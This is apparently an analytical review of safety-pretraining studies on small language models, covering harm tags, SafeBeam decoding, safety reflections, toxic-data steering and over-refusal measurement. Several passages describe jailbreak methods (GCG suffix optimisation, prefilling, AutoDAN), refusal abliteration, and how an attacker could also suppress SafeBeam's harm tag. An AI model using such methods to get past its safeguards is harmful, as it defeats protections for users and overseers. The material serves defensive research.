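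The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. It can't know exactly where the next tag will appear, so the best it can do is estimate how likely the text is to be harmful and multiply by the tagging rate:

$$p(\text{tag}\mid x_{<t})\approx 0.05\times p(\text{unsafe}\mid x_{<t})$$

The model should give the tag a probability of about 4.5% if the text so far has a 90% chance of being from a harmful page, and about 0.1% if that chance is 2%. It therefore learns to detect harm through ordinary next-token prediction, and a developer can read its estimate at any point in an answer.

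Most of SafeLM's training text has no tags, so untagged prompts should resemble the text it was trained on, whereas unlabelled text may have been unfamiliar to Korbak and colleagues' model. This is a reason to expect the tags themselves to reduce capability only slightly, but the effect needs to be measured. The researchers tried inserting tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

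### How SafeBeam uses the tag

An ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, and extends them together in search of the most probable complete answer. SafeBeam adds a safety check at every step:

1. Extend each beam with several of its most probable next tokens. Each extension is a candidate.
2. Run the model once on every candidate and read the probability that the following token would be the tag.
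3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

Suppose someone asks for a speech urging violence, and four candidates have tag probabilities of 4.5%, 4%, 1% and 0.2%. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are by far the most natural continuations, and continues from the other two.

The rule has no minimum level of risk, so SafeBeam discards half the candidates even when all of them are harmless. For the question "What is 7 times 8?", the candidates might be 56, 54, 63 and 48, with tag probabilities of 0.03%, 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.04%. These differences are meaningless, but SafeBeam would drop 56 and 48 and choose between two wrong answers. How often this happens depends on the model, and could be measured by running tests such as GSM8K with SafeBeam switched on. A threshold that let low-risk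 candidates through would be an easy fix.

### Which parts made the model safer

Every model in the main safety comparison had the same basic post-training on ordinary conversations and two public safety datasets, so the raw-data model is a reasonable stand-in for conventional practice. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K and tested it on harmful requests from four public collections. The table shows the attack success rate after this benign fine-tuning as they added each part.

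| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Score-0 pages only | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of this, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model slightly less safe. The researchers say this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference is small. If the four collections had about 1,000 requests between them, sampling error alone would give it a margin of about 4.3 points either way, and a new training seed would add more. But the result has some support from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team in which safe-only data also produced the least safe base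 model. There is at least no sign that strict filtering protected the model.

Moral education brought the smallest gain in Maini and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as bringing the largest. Adding rewritten pages to the score-0 corpus lowered the rate by 10.2 points, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by another 5.1. Moral education also had the smallest effect in proportion to the rate before each addition. However, it was added last, after some of the easier improvements had been made, and it was based on the same pages as the refusals, so its measured effect might have been larger in a different order.

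The 8.5-point improvement from the refusal dialogues could come from the extra examples of refusing, from their use in pretraining, or from both, since the dialogues look much like the examples in conventional safety training. To find out whether the timing matters, the researchers would have to train the raw-data model on the same dialogues during post-training.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tried to remove the refusal behaviour inside these models and found that combined interventions resisted this better than refusal data alone.

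### How much SafeBeam contributes

The abstract gives a reduction from 38.8% to 8.4%, and the introduction gives 8.3%. Both refer to the model with SafeBeam. A chart that follows the models through three stages of training shows what happens without it:

| Model and decoding | Base model | After post-training | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, ordinary decoding | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
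| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining lowered the final rate by 15.8 points. SafeBeam lowered it by another 14.7 points, so each accounts for about half of the improvement. For the base models, Maini and colleagues write that the raw-data model's 44% was four times the safety-pretrained model's 11%, but the 11% also depends on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the ratio is about 1.5.

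The tags may not have improved safety on their own. The middle row appears to be the tagged model with SafeBeam switched off. If so, its final rate of 23.0% is slightly worse than the 20.0% of the model trained on all the new text without tags. The gap could be noise, or the raw harmful pages that come with the tags might have made the model a little less safe. The tags seem to matter mainly because SafeBeam needs them.

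Part of SafeBeam's effect might come from the beam search rather than the tags. Small models tend to produce short or repetitive text with beam search, and the judge had instructions not to count vague or very short answers as harmful. Running the tagged model with ordinary beam search would separate the two effects.

The table also shows that fine-tuning undid most of the effect of post-training. Post-training had brought every model below 2%, but fine-tuning on school mathematics returned the raw-data model to 88% of its original rate and the safety-pretrained model to 80%. These percentages are approximate because the tests of base models used the beginnings of harmful texts and the later tests used requests. The researchers describe the increase in safety-pretrained models as "marginal", which is hard to accept when the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. The safety-pretrained models ended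 up safer mostly because they had started out safer, which is still useful to anyone who fine-tunes an open model.

The researchers also tested a model that had ordinary pretraining and saw the tag only when it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. After benign fine-tuning, this model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model pretrained with tags. They conclude that the tag has to be there from the start.

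The difference in timing can't explain the whole gap, because the 8% figure appears to be for the full recipe. Its rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% without tags. A cleaner experiment would give both models that text, add tags to the pretraining of only one, and use SafeBeam on both. Tags added only in fine-tuning might still do worse, but probably by less than 22 points.

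### What happened to general capability

Maini and colleagues tested four versions of the model on nine benchmarks. Two of these have not appeared earlier in this report. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a word in a sentence refers to. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Chance | Raw data | Score 0 only | With rewriting | With refusals and moral lessons |
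|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 25 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| ARC Easy | 25 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 25 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
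| Average | | 42.8 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |

The averages rule out a large general loss. The raw-data model and the model with all the new text differ by 0.1 points, a smaller gap than an earlier study found among three training runs of the same recipe. But the average gives equal weight to tests that could not have detected a loss. All four models did no better than guessing on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU they were barely above chance, so the raw-data model's score could fall only 2.4 points before reaching chance.

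The results on the two benchmarks without answer options are more worrying. The model trained with all the new text scored lower than the raw-data model on both GSM8K (4.7% versus 7.0%) and TriviaQA (33.3% versus 35.2%). These losses don't show in the overall average because the average of the other seven benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 49.7%, mostly due to WinoGrande.

The number of GSM8K problems the model solved fell from about 92 to 62, a drop of a third, or 2.3 percentage points. Sampling error would explain a drop of about 1.8 points, and the usual variation between training seeds might raise that to 2.1. The observed drop is slightly larger, but the worst of nine benchmark results will often look significant by chance. The scores also went down, up and down again as the researchers added each part, which looks more like noise than a steady effect. Sam and colleagues trained a model of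 the same size with this kind of safety data from the start, and it scored 7.4%, which makes a real loss of arithmetic ability less likely.

The 1.9-point drop on TriviaQA is harder to dismiss as noise. The test has more than 11,000 questions, so the margin from sampling error is only about 1.2 points, though variation between seeds would raise it to about 1.8. Rewriting could plausibly have caused the drop, since it can lose names, dates and places. If the rewritten pages had preserved the facts that filtering removes, adding them should have raised the score above the score-0 model's 34.6%, but it fell to 33.0%. The total amount of training text stayed fixed, so the rewritten text may have displaced pages with more facts.

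This also weakens one of the main arguments for rewriting, Maini and colleagues' warning that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual knowledge. The score-0 model did about as well as the raw-data model on average and lost only 0.6 points on TriviaQA. At this scale, the attack success rate is the better argument for rewriting. However, benchmarks of general knowledge may contain few questions about the topics that the filter removes, such as violence, drugs and extremism. A test on those topics would show more directly whether rewriting preserves knowledge that filtering loses.

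None of the four models had tags, and none of the tests used SafeBeam. The headline claim of an 8.4% attack success rate with no loss of capability therefore combines one system's safety result with other systems' capability scores. Maini and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, citing "no performance degradation on general tasks". Tags alone probably do little harm, for the reasons given above. The effect of SafeBeam is less certain, especially on GSM8K and TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer. SafeBeam doesn't affect multiple-choice tests that only compare the probabilities of the given options.

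The research group's downloadable assistant, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, also seems to be one of the untagged models. The checkpoint name on its page lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but no tags. Its closest match in the safety results is therefore the model that complied with 20.0% of harmful requests after benign fine-tuning. Tagged checkpoints also exist, so other researchers could run the missing tests.

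The experiment also can't measure any capability lost to conventional safety training, because all the models had that training after pretraining. A developer who wants to avoid such a loss needs to know whether safety pretraining allows lighter post-training, or none. SafeLM probably still needs some, since attacks on the base model succeeded 28.8% of the time with ordinary decoding.

### Two accounts of over-refusal

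Maini and colleagues report in their introduction that over-refusal causes a modest loss of helpfulness, and they refer readers to the evaluation section. There, however, they write that safety pretraining does not seem to reduce helpfulness, and in the chart caption that helpfulness stays the same or improves. The introduction and the evaluation section contradict each other unless they refer to different models or tests.

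The chart covers 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a collection of questions that sound harmful or controversial. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model gave a helpful answer, gave an irrelevant one, or refused partly or completely. When two models each refuse about a fifth of the 300 requests, the difference between their refusal rates has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so a modest increase in refusals could easily go unnoticed.

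The main over-refusal count may also miss some of the tagged model's failures. If the model produces the tag itself, its answer stops. The judge had a separate category for these cases, while the researchers define over-refusal as a partial or full refusal. A person who asks a harmless question and gets half an answer is served at least as badly as someone who gets a polite refusal. Sam and colleagues suggest replacing such an answer with a standard refusal message, which would make it an over-refusal in practice.

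### The extra computation

By the $6ND$ rule, training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes

$$6\times(1.7\times10^{9})\times(6\times10^{11})\approx 6.1\times10^{21}$$

operations. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes $2ND$, or about $1.6\times10^{21}$, which is a quarter of that. The rewriting model also has to read the original pages. If they are about as long as the rewritten ones, the total comes to half the computation of pretraining. In one passage, Maini and colleagues put their synthetic data at 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and writing that much would take nearly four-fifths as much computation as pretraining.

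Scoring could take even more computation. If Qwen2.5-7B scored all 600 billion tokens, it used about $8.4\times10^{21}$ operations, 1.4 times as many as pretraining. Scoring takes more computation than pretraining once Qwen has scored about 440 billion tokens. The researchers say they filtered 600 billion tokens and combined the scores of Qwen and the small classifier, which suggests Qwen scored most of the corpus. But they don't give a token count for Qwen, and they may not have needed to score the mathematics and code.

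Scoring the whole corpus and writing SafeWeb would together take about $1.0\times10^{22}$ operations, enough to train the raw-data model on another 980 billion tokens. If SafeLM were the only model ever to use the data, a comparison at equal computation would therefore be much less favourable to it than the table of benchmarks is.

A smaller scorer might have worked about as well. One classifier the researchers tested, with 560 million parameters, caught 92% of the pages with a score of 1 or more, slightly more than Qwen caught alone. Running it on the whole corpus would take about 11% as much computation as pretraining.

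For larger models, the same preparation is a much smaller part of the total. If a scorer has $M$ parameters and the model in training has $N$, the ratio of scoring to training is

$$\frac{2MD}{6ND}=\frac{M}{3N}$$

and the amount of text $D$ cancels out. The table applies this to a 7-billion-parameter scorer and adds the computation for writing a sixth of the corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model.

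| Parameters of the model in training | Scoring, share of training | Writing, share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 137% | 26% |
| 7 billion | 33% | 6% |
| 70 billion | 3% | 0.6% |

Other developers can avoid most of the preparation if they train on the same text. Maini and colleagues offer the refusals, the moral lessons and a small safety classifier for download on the project's website, and SafeWeb is also public. But a large model would need far more than 600 billion tokens, so its developer would have to score and rewrite new pages. A large model might also learn less than a small one from text written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developer would then need a larger model to write the text, and reusing the public data would avoid less of the work.

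SafeBeam's extra computation does not shrink proportionally as models grow. With four beams and four candidates per beam, SafeBeam runs the model on 16 candidates for each token of the answer, while ordinary sampling runs it once per token.

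## When in pretraining to start

Maini and colleagues mixed safety text into the corpus from the first token, without testing whether the early start mattered. Sam and colleagues used the same data and 1.7-billion-parameter model, but varied when the safety text first appeared. With ordinary decoding, introducing the safety text 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining usually produced the safest models. With SafeBeam, which uses the harm tag to steer each answer, starting at the beginning usually worked best. Timing made little clear difference to general capability.

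### Four starting points

Every model trained on 600 billion tokens. Before its starting point, a model trained only on score-0 pages, which are suitable for everyone. After that, the corpus also contained the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, and for some models, tagged harmful text. The starting points were 0%, 20% (120 billion tokens) and 60% (360 billion) of the way through training. A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained on safe-only data throughout. All of them then had the same safety post-training, followed by benign fine-tuning on GSM8K.

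A later start also means less safety text, since the 60% model trained on the full mixture for only 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety text did not consistently make a model safer, which is a fair argument that quantity isn't the whole explanation. However, they appear to have pretrained each version only once, using 32 H100 chips for about a week, so a small difference between the 0% and 20% models could come from the random seed.

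Most developers' models begin with raw web text, but none of these did. The experiment therefore shows when to end a safe-only phase, which may not be the best time to add safety text to an ordinary corpus. The difference in starting data could also explain an apparent conflict with Korbak and colleagues, who found that feedback worked better from the start of training than in the last half. The models they gave feedback late had already learned from toxic text, while those that Sam and colleagues gave safety text late had seen very little of it.

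### Safety with and without SafeBeam

The table gives the starting points that produced the safest models.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after benign fine-tuning. Among the base models with ordinary decoding, the safe-only model was the least safe, in line with the SafeLM result.

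The last row covers GCG, a stronger attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. The string begins as all x's, and the search replaces tokens over 500 steps to make the model more likely to start its answer with "Sure". With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack much better than the one that started at 0%. The best starting point for SafeBeam therefore depends on whether the developer is more worried about plain harmful requests or optimised attacks.

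The search optimized only for making "Sure" more likely, not for lowering the probability of the harm tag that SafeBeam reads. An attacker with access to the model's weights could do both, so the test probably overstates how well SafeBeam would hold up against someone who knew about it.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, because safety text can then build on already stable concepts. Safety text at the start might instead teach shallow rules. SafeBeam needs an accurate estimate of the tag's probability, and a model gets more training in estimating it if the tags are present from the beginning. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

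If a later start works well enough, it also saves computation. Writing SafeLM's new text took at least a quarter as much computation as training the model. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining would use 40% as much of that text, which would lower the figure to about a tenth. The developer would still have to score the corpus to find safe pages for the first phase.

### Refusing ordinary requests

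Sam and colleagues measured over-refusal on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. With ordinary decoding, the models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often than the others. Few Alpaca requests sound dangerous, so this is an easier test than XSTest or PHTest.

With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. Sam and colleagues attribute this to a more accurate harm tag, which lets SafeBeam discard the right candidates. The share could also rise simply because the model refuses requests it would have answered badly. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 harmless requests, 76 of them helpfully. If it then refuses ten of the requests it had answered unhelpfully, the helpful share of its answers rises from 80% to 89%, but the number of helpful answers is still 76. The share of all requests that receive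 a helpful answer would be a better measure.

### General capability

Sam and colleagues used seven of the nine benchmarks used for SafeLM, leaving out MMLU and ARC-Easy. The figures below are percentages, and the last column is the average without TriviaQA.

| Start of safety text | Average of seven | TriviaQA | Average of other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
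| 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| Never (safe-only) | 36.1 | 6.0 | 41.1 |

The model that started at 0% has the highest average, 1.1 points above the safe-only model. Nearly all of that lead comes from TriviaQA. On the other six tests the lead is 0.2 points, well within the usual variation between training runs. The model that started at 60% is about half a point below the safe-only model, a difference that could also be noise.

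The TriviaQA gap is far too large to be sampling error, but it may have little to do with knowledge. Maini and colleagues' SafeLM models scored between 33% and 35% on the same test, and the safe-only model did slightly better than the one trained on all the new text. Sam and colleagues' scores are likely lower because, as their appendix reports, they gave the models no worked examples on TriviaQA. The test normally accepts only answers that match a list, so a base model that hasn't been shown the format can get no credit for a correct answer if it gives it in a long sentence. If Maini and colleagues included worked examples, that would explain their much higher scores.

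Models that started on safety text earlier in pretraining may have done better because the text contains many conversations, which could have taught them to answer questions directly. If so, their advantage would mostly disappear when the prompt includes worked examples.

The other benchmarks fit this explanation. On the same six tests, SafeLM's published scores average 41.3% for the model with all the new text and 41.0% for the safe-only model, nearly the same as the 41.3% and 41.1% here. The two teams' models therefore seem about equally capable, except on the one test where the prompts probably differed.

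Sam and colleagues conclude that safety interventions do not meaningfully reduce capability and may slightly improve it, which they attribute to the quality of the synthetic text. But they have no model trained on unmodified data. Their table compares adding safety text with only removing harmful pages, so it can't show how either affects capability relative to ordinary pretraining. The closest substitute is SafeLM's raw-data model, which averages 41.1% on the six tests. That makes a large loss unlikely, although one of the six is CommonsenseQA, where SafeLM's models scored no better than chance.

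### What a linear probe shows

Sam and colleagues also looked at whether the timing changed how the models represent harmful text internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The network itself stays fixed. If $h$ is the list of numbers in the last layer after the final token of a text, the probe estimates

$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

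where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A probe this simple can succeed only if safe and harmful texts already lie largely on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

Each probe was trained on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, labeled by GPT-4o-mini, and tested on other texts. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe text higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Starting earlier improved separation, slightly without tags and more with them, and the model with tags from the beginning had the highest AUC.

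The result for tagged models follows partly from how they predict the harm tag. A language model computes the score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of its last-layer activity, and the harm tag is one of those tokens. A model that predicts the tag well must therefore have a set of weights that separates harmful text from safe text. SafeBeam uses that same prediction, which helps explain why it works better with early tags. With ordinary decoding, the prediction does not necessarily steer the model away from harmful text.

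A network can also store information it doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet probes recovered it from the networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy was about the same for networks trained on sentences in mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training.

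Chat models can also recognise harm without refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that when a model complied with a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still resembled its activity for harmful requests it refused. Similarly, in Sam and colleagues' results, the models that started at 0% separated harmful text best, but those that started at 20% or 60% were usually safer with ordinary decoding.

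To find out whether a model uses a distinction, researchers have to change the relevant activity and see whether the output changes. Zhao and colleagues did this in finished chat models and found that pushing the activity in a "harmful" direction made the models treat harmless requests as harmful.

### Why some harmful text may help

A similar experiment may explain why safe-only data does so badly. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs to see enough toxic text to form a clear internal concept of toxicity, which developers can then suppress. If the concept is poorly formed, suppressing it also disturbs other things the model has learned.

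Like Young's model of the alignment tax, the argument treats concepts as directions in a network's internal activity, which overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless concept such as informal speech, moving the activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 0.2 units away from informal speech.

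Li and colleagues first tested this on a tiny network that had to fit twelve artificial patterns into four dimensions. When four of the patterns were rare in the training data, their directions were more entangled than those of the other eight. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, the entanglement fell towards the average for the other eight, about 0.8.

They then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 20 to 26 billion tokens. The clean text came from C4, a filtered web corpus, and the toxic text from 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant, raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and did two training runs for each mixture.

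Probes on individual parts of the network modestly supported the idea. Their average accuracy at recognising toxic text was about one point higher with 25% toxic data than with none. More of the probes were also very accurate, which matters more for steering. But the researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny network, and a more accurate probe in Olmo doesn't show that the toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts.

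For the causal test, they identified the 30 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) whose activity best distinguished toxic text. While the model wrote, they shifted that activity away from toxicity at three different strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, and post-training with DPO. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. It also gives next-token loss on ordinary web text as a measure of general capability. Lower is better for both toxicity and loss.

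| Pretraining data | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
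| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Toxic data made the model more toxic before treatment, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model treated the same way. About 10% toxic data worked best for steering. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right share for their own models by experiment.

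The same strong steering also did more damage to the model trained with toxic data, raising its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the true next token fell by 46%, compared with 24% for the clean model. This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts smaller side effects from a cleaner direction, although the same steering strength may not shift both models equally.

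Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. The model trained with toxic data had a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. The first model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) and about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). Adding toxic data therefore clearly improved the trade-off between toxicity and capability on ToxiGen but hardly improved it on RealToxicityPrompts, at least with that much steering.

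The DPO result is more relevant to ordinary practice, since many developers already use DPO. With 10% toxic data, toxicity after DPO was 11 points lower on ToxiGen and 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts than with clean data, while the loss was only 0.02 higher. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the reduction was only two points on each test.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, the GCG attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the model trained with toxic data and 46% against the clean one. The 7.5-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Without steering, the rates were 82% and 80%, respectively.

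Adding toxic data did not clearly lower scores on general benchmarks. In models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU rose from 31.2% with clean data to 32.8% with 20% toxic data, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average over eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%. ARC Challenge could not have shown a drop, because every model scored only 25% or 26%, about the same as guessing.

These results don't mean that raw toxic text makes a base model safer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the clean model was the less toxic one until the researchers intervened. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the safe-only base model was the least safe even before post-training. But the alternatives had trained on explanations and refusals, and the test measured harmful completions rather than toxicity. Rewritten pages might give a model as clear a concept of harm as raw pages do, without teaching it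 to write abuse. Steering Sam and colleagues' models along their probe directions and measuring the loss on ordinary text would test this directly.

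## Safety reflections written into the pretraining text

A developer who keeps harmful text in the corpus can also train the model to comment on it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) insert a short verdict into the training text about every hundred words, stating whether the last passage was safe. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who added toxic text to a clean corpus.) Their 1.7-billion-parameter model learns to write the same verdicts on its own answers and to stop if a verdict is "Unsafe". It resisted prompt-based attacks far better than an ordinary model did, and its average benchmark score was 0.8 points lower. But most of the resistance came from using the same verdicts in post-training, and plain fine-tuning on benign data harmed its safety more than the ordinary model's.

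### What a reflection is

Li and colleagues split each document into sentences and merge neighbouring sentences into segments with a maximum length, for example 100 words. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, an open safety classifier with 600 million parameters, then labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category such as "Violent" for unsafe segments. They insert this label, which they call a safety reflection, directly after the segment, between two tags that mark it as thinking. After an unsafe label, they also insert the token that marks the end of a text.

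Here is an invented passage, with shorter segments than the real ones:

> Most garden sheds need a coat of preservative every few years. Dry wood burns quickly, so keep petrol somewhere else. My neighbour's shed is bone dry, and one night soon I am going to burn it down with him inside.

With reflections, shown in italics, it becomes:

> Most garden sheds need a coat of preservative every few years. Dry wood burns quickly, so keep petrol somewhere else. *(Safe)* My neighbour's shed is bone dry, and one night soon I am going to burn it down with him inside. *(Unsafe: Violent) (end of text)*

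The rest of the document follows as before. The reflections apparently count towards the pretraining loss like any other tokens, since Li and colleagues describe the model as learning to monitor safety as part of language modelling. The threat seems to count too, so the model practises writing threats as well as judging them.

In post-training, each example answer starts with a reflection on the user's request and includes further reflections after each segment. The finished model writes these reflections itself. When it writes "Unsafe" about its own answer, it should then produce the end-of-text token, which stops the answer.

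Reflections come after the text, unlike the control tokens in conditional training, which come before it, so the model can apply them to its own writing. They appear at regular intervals, not at random like SafeLM's harm tags, and they work without SafeBeam. Adding reflections leaves the harmful passage in place, unlike the rephrasing by Maini and colleagues. It also needs only one classifier pass over the existing text.

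In practice, the "reflection" is a label of a word or two at the end of a passage. It contains no reasoning, so the name overstates what it is.

The spacing limits what the method can prevent. If the model recognises a harmful segment with probability $d$, and its errors are independent, then $k$ harmful segments in a row all get through with probability

$$(1-d)^k$$

In a test on answers written by another model, it recognised 87.6% of the unsafe ones. At that rate, it would miss one harmful segment about 12% of the time and, if its errors were independent, two in a row less than 2% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because an answer that sounds innocent in one segment is likely to sound innocent in the next. The user may also have read up to 100 harmful words before the first verdict, unless the provider holds the answer back.

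### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Li and colleagues argue against relying on clean data because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. For example, a patient needs to know that a drug can cause heart failure, but a model that has learned this may also be able to tell a poisoner which drug causes it.

To test this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 effects. A statement counts as harmful only if it goes from a dangerous effect to a drug that causes it, so stating a given drug's effect is harmless even if the effect is dangerous. They trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then taught them to refuse harmful questions.

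Removing the harmful statements from pretraining did not stop the models from answering those questions. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the filtered model gave the right drug 30.6% of the time, and after benign fine-tuning it did so 43.2% of the time. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Adding reflections to the filtered text lowered the rates to 7.6% and 2.2%.

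The 2.2% figure may make reflections look more effective than they are. Li and colleagues give the same figure elsewhere for fine-tuning that included some of the original post-training data, a precaution that also works well for ordinary models. If the filtered and rewritten models were fine-tuned without that data, the comparison was unfair to them. The rewriting also used a template that called the effect dangerous, a poor substitute for SafeLM's explanations.

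Removing every statement about a dangerous effect made both attacks fail almost every time, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The paper attributes this drop to a lack of training data. A simpler explanation is that about a third of the test questions seem to require the removed facts. A model that missed all of those questions but still got 73.5% of the others right would score about 49%, which is below 53.9%, so the model may have lost nothing else.

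### Attacks through the prompt

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, SafeLM's main source of web text. They then post-trained the models on part of Tulu 3, a public collection that includes refusals and defences against jailbreaks. The ordinary model had the same data without reflections, so it represents conventional safety post-training. Li and colleagues did not train a safe-only or rephrased model on this corpus. SafeLM is an imperfect substitute for those models because it had about 600 billion tokens and different post-training.

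All three models refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so reflections could help only against deliberate attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. GCG adds an optimised string to the request, and AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with GCG tested on two sets of requests.

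| Model | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 65.2 | 19.1 | 44.0 | 4.8 |
| SafeLM | 60.9 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 6.3 |
| Reflections in pretraining only | 57.6 | 39.8 | 63.8 | 2.0 |
| Reflections in post-training only | 18.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Reflections in both | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Using reflections only in post-training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 47 points, and adding them to pretraining cut it by another 12. With 330 requests, the second drop is well beyond sampling error, though each model seems to come from a single pretraining run. Adding reflections to pretraining helped less on AdvBench and not at all on DirectHarm4 or AutoDAN. Using them only in pretraining made the model more vulnerable to GCG, perhaps because post-training on text without reflections taught it to stop writing them.

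The scoring for the first three attacks was lenient toward the model. An attack counted as successful only if another language model judged the answer harmful and the answer contained no refusal phrase or unsafe verdict. A model that wrote a harmful paragraph and then "Unsafe" would count as safe. In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues report the other model's judgement separately, and by that measure reflections in both stages still did better than both SafeLM and no reflections. In one published example, an attacker wrote the start of an answer about breaking into a car, and the model added one nonsensical sentence before stopping itself.

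Before post-training, when given harmful texts to complete, the ordinary base model had an attack success rate of 9.9%, compared with 2.9% for the model pretrained with reflections. Pretraining therefore taught the behaviour, but ordinary post-training largely removed it.

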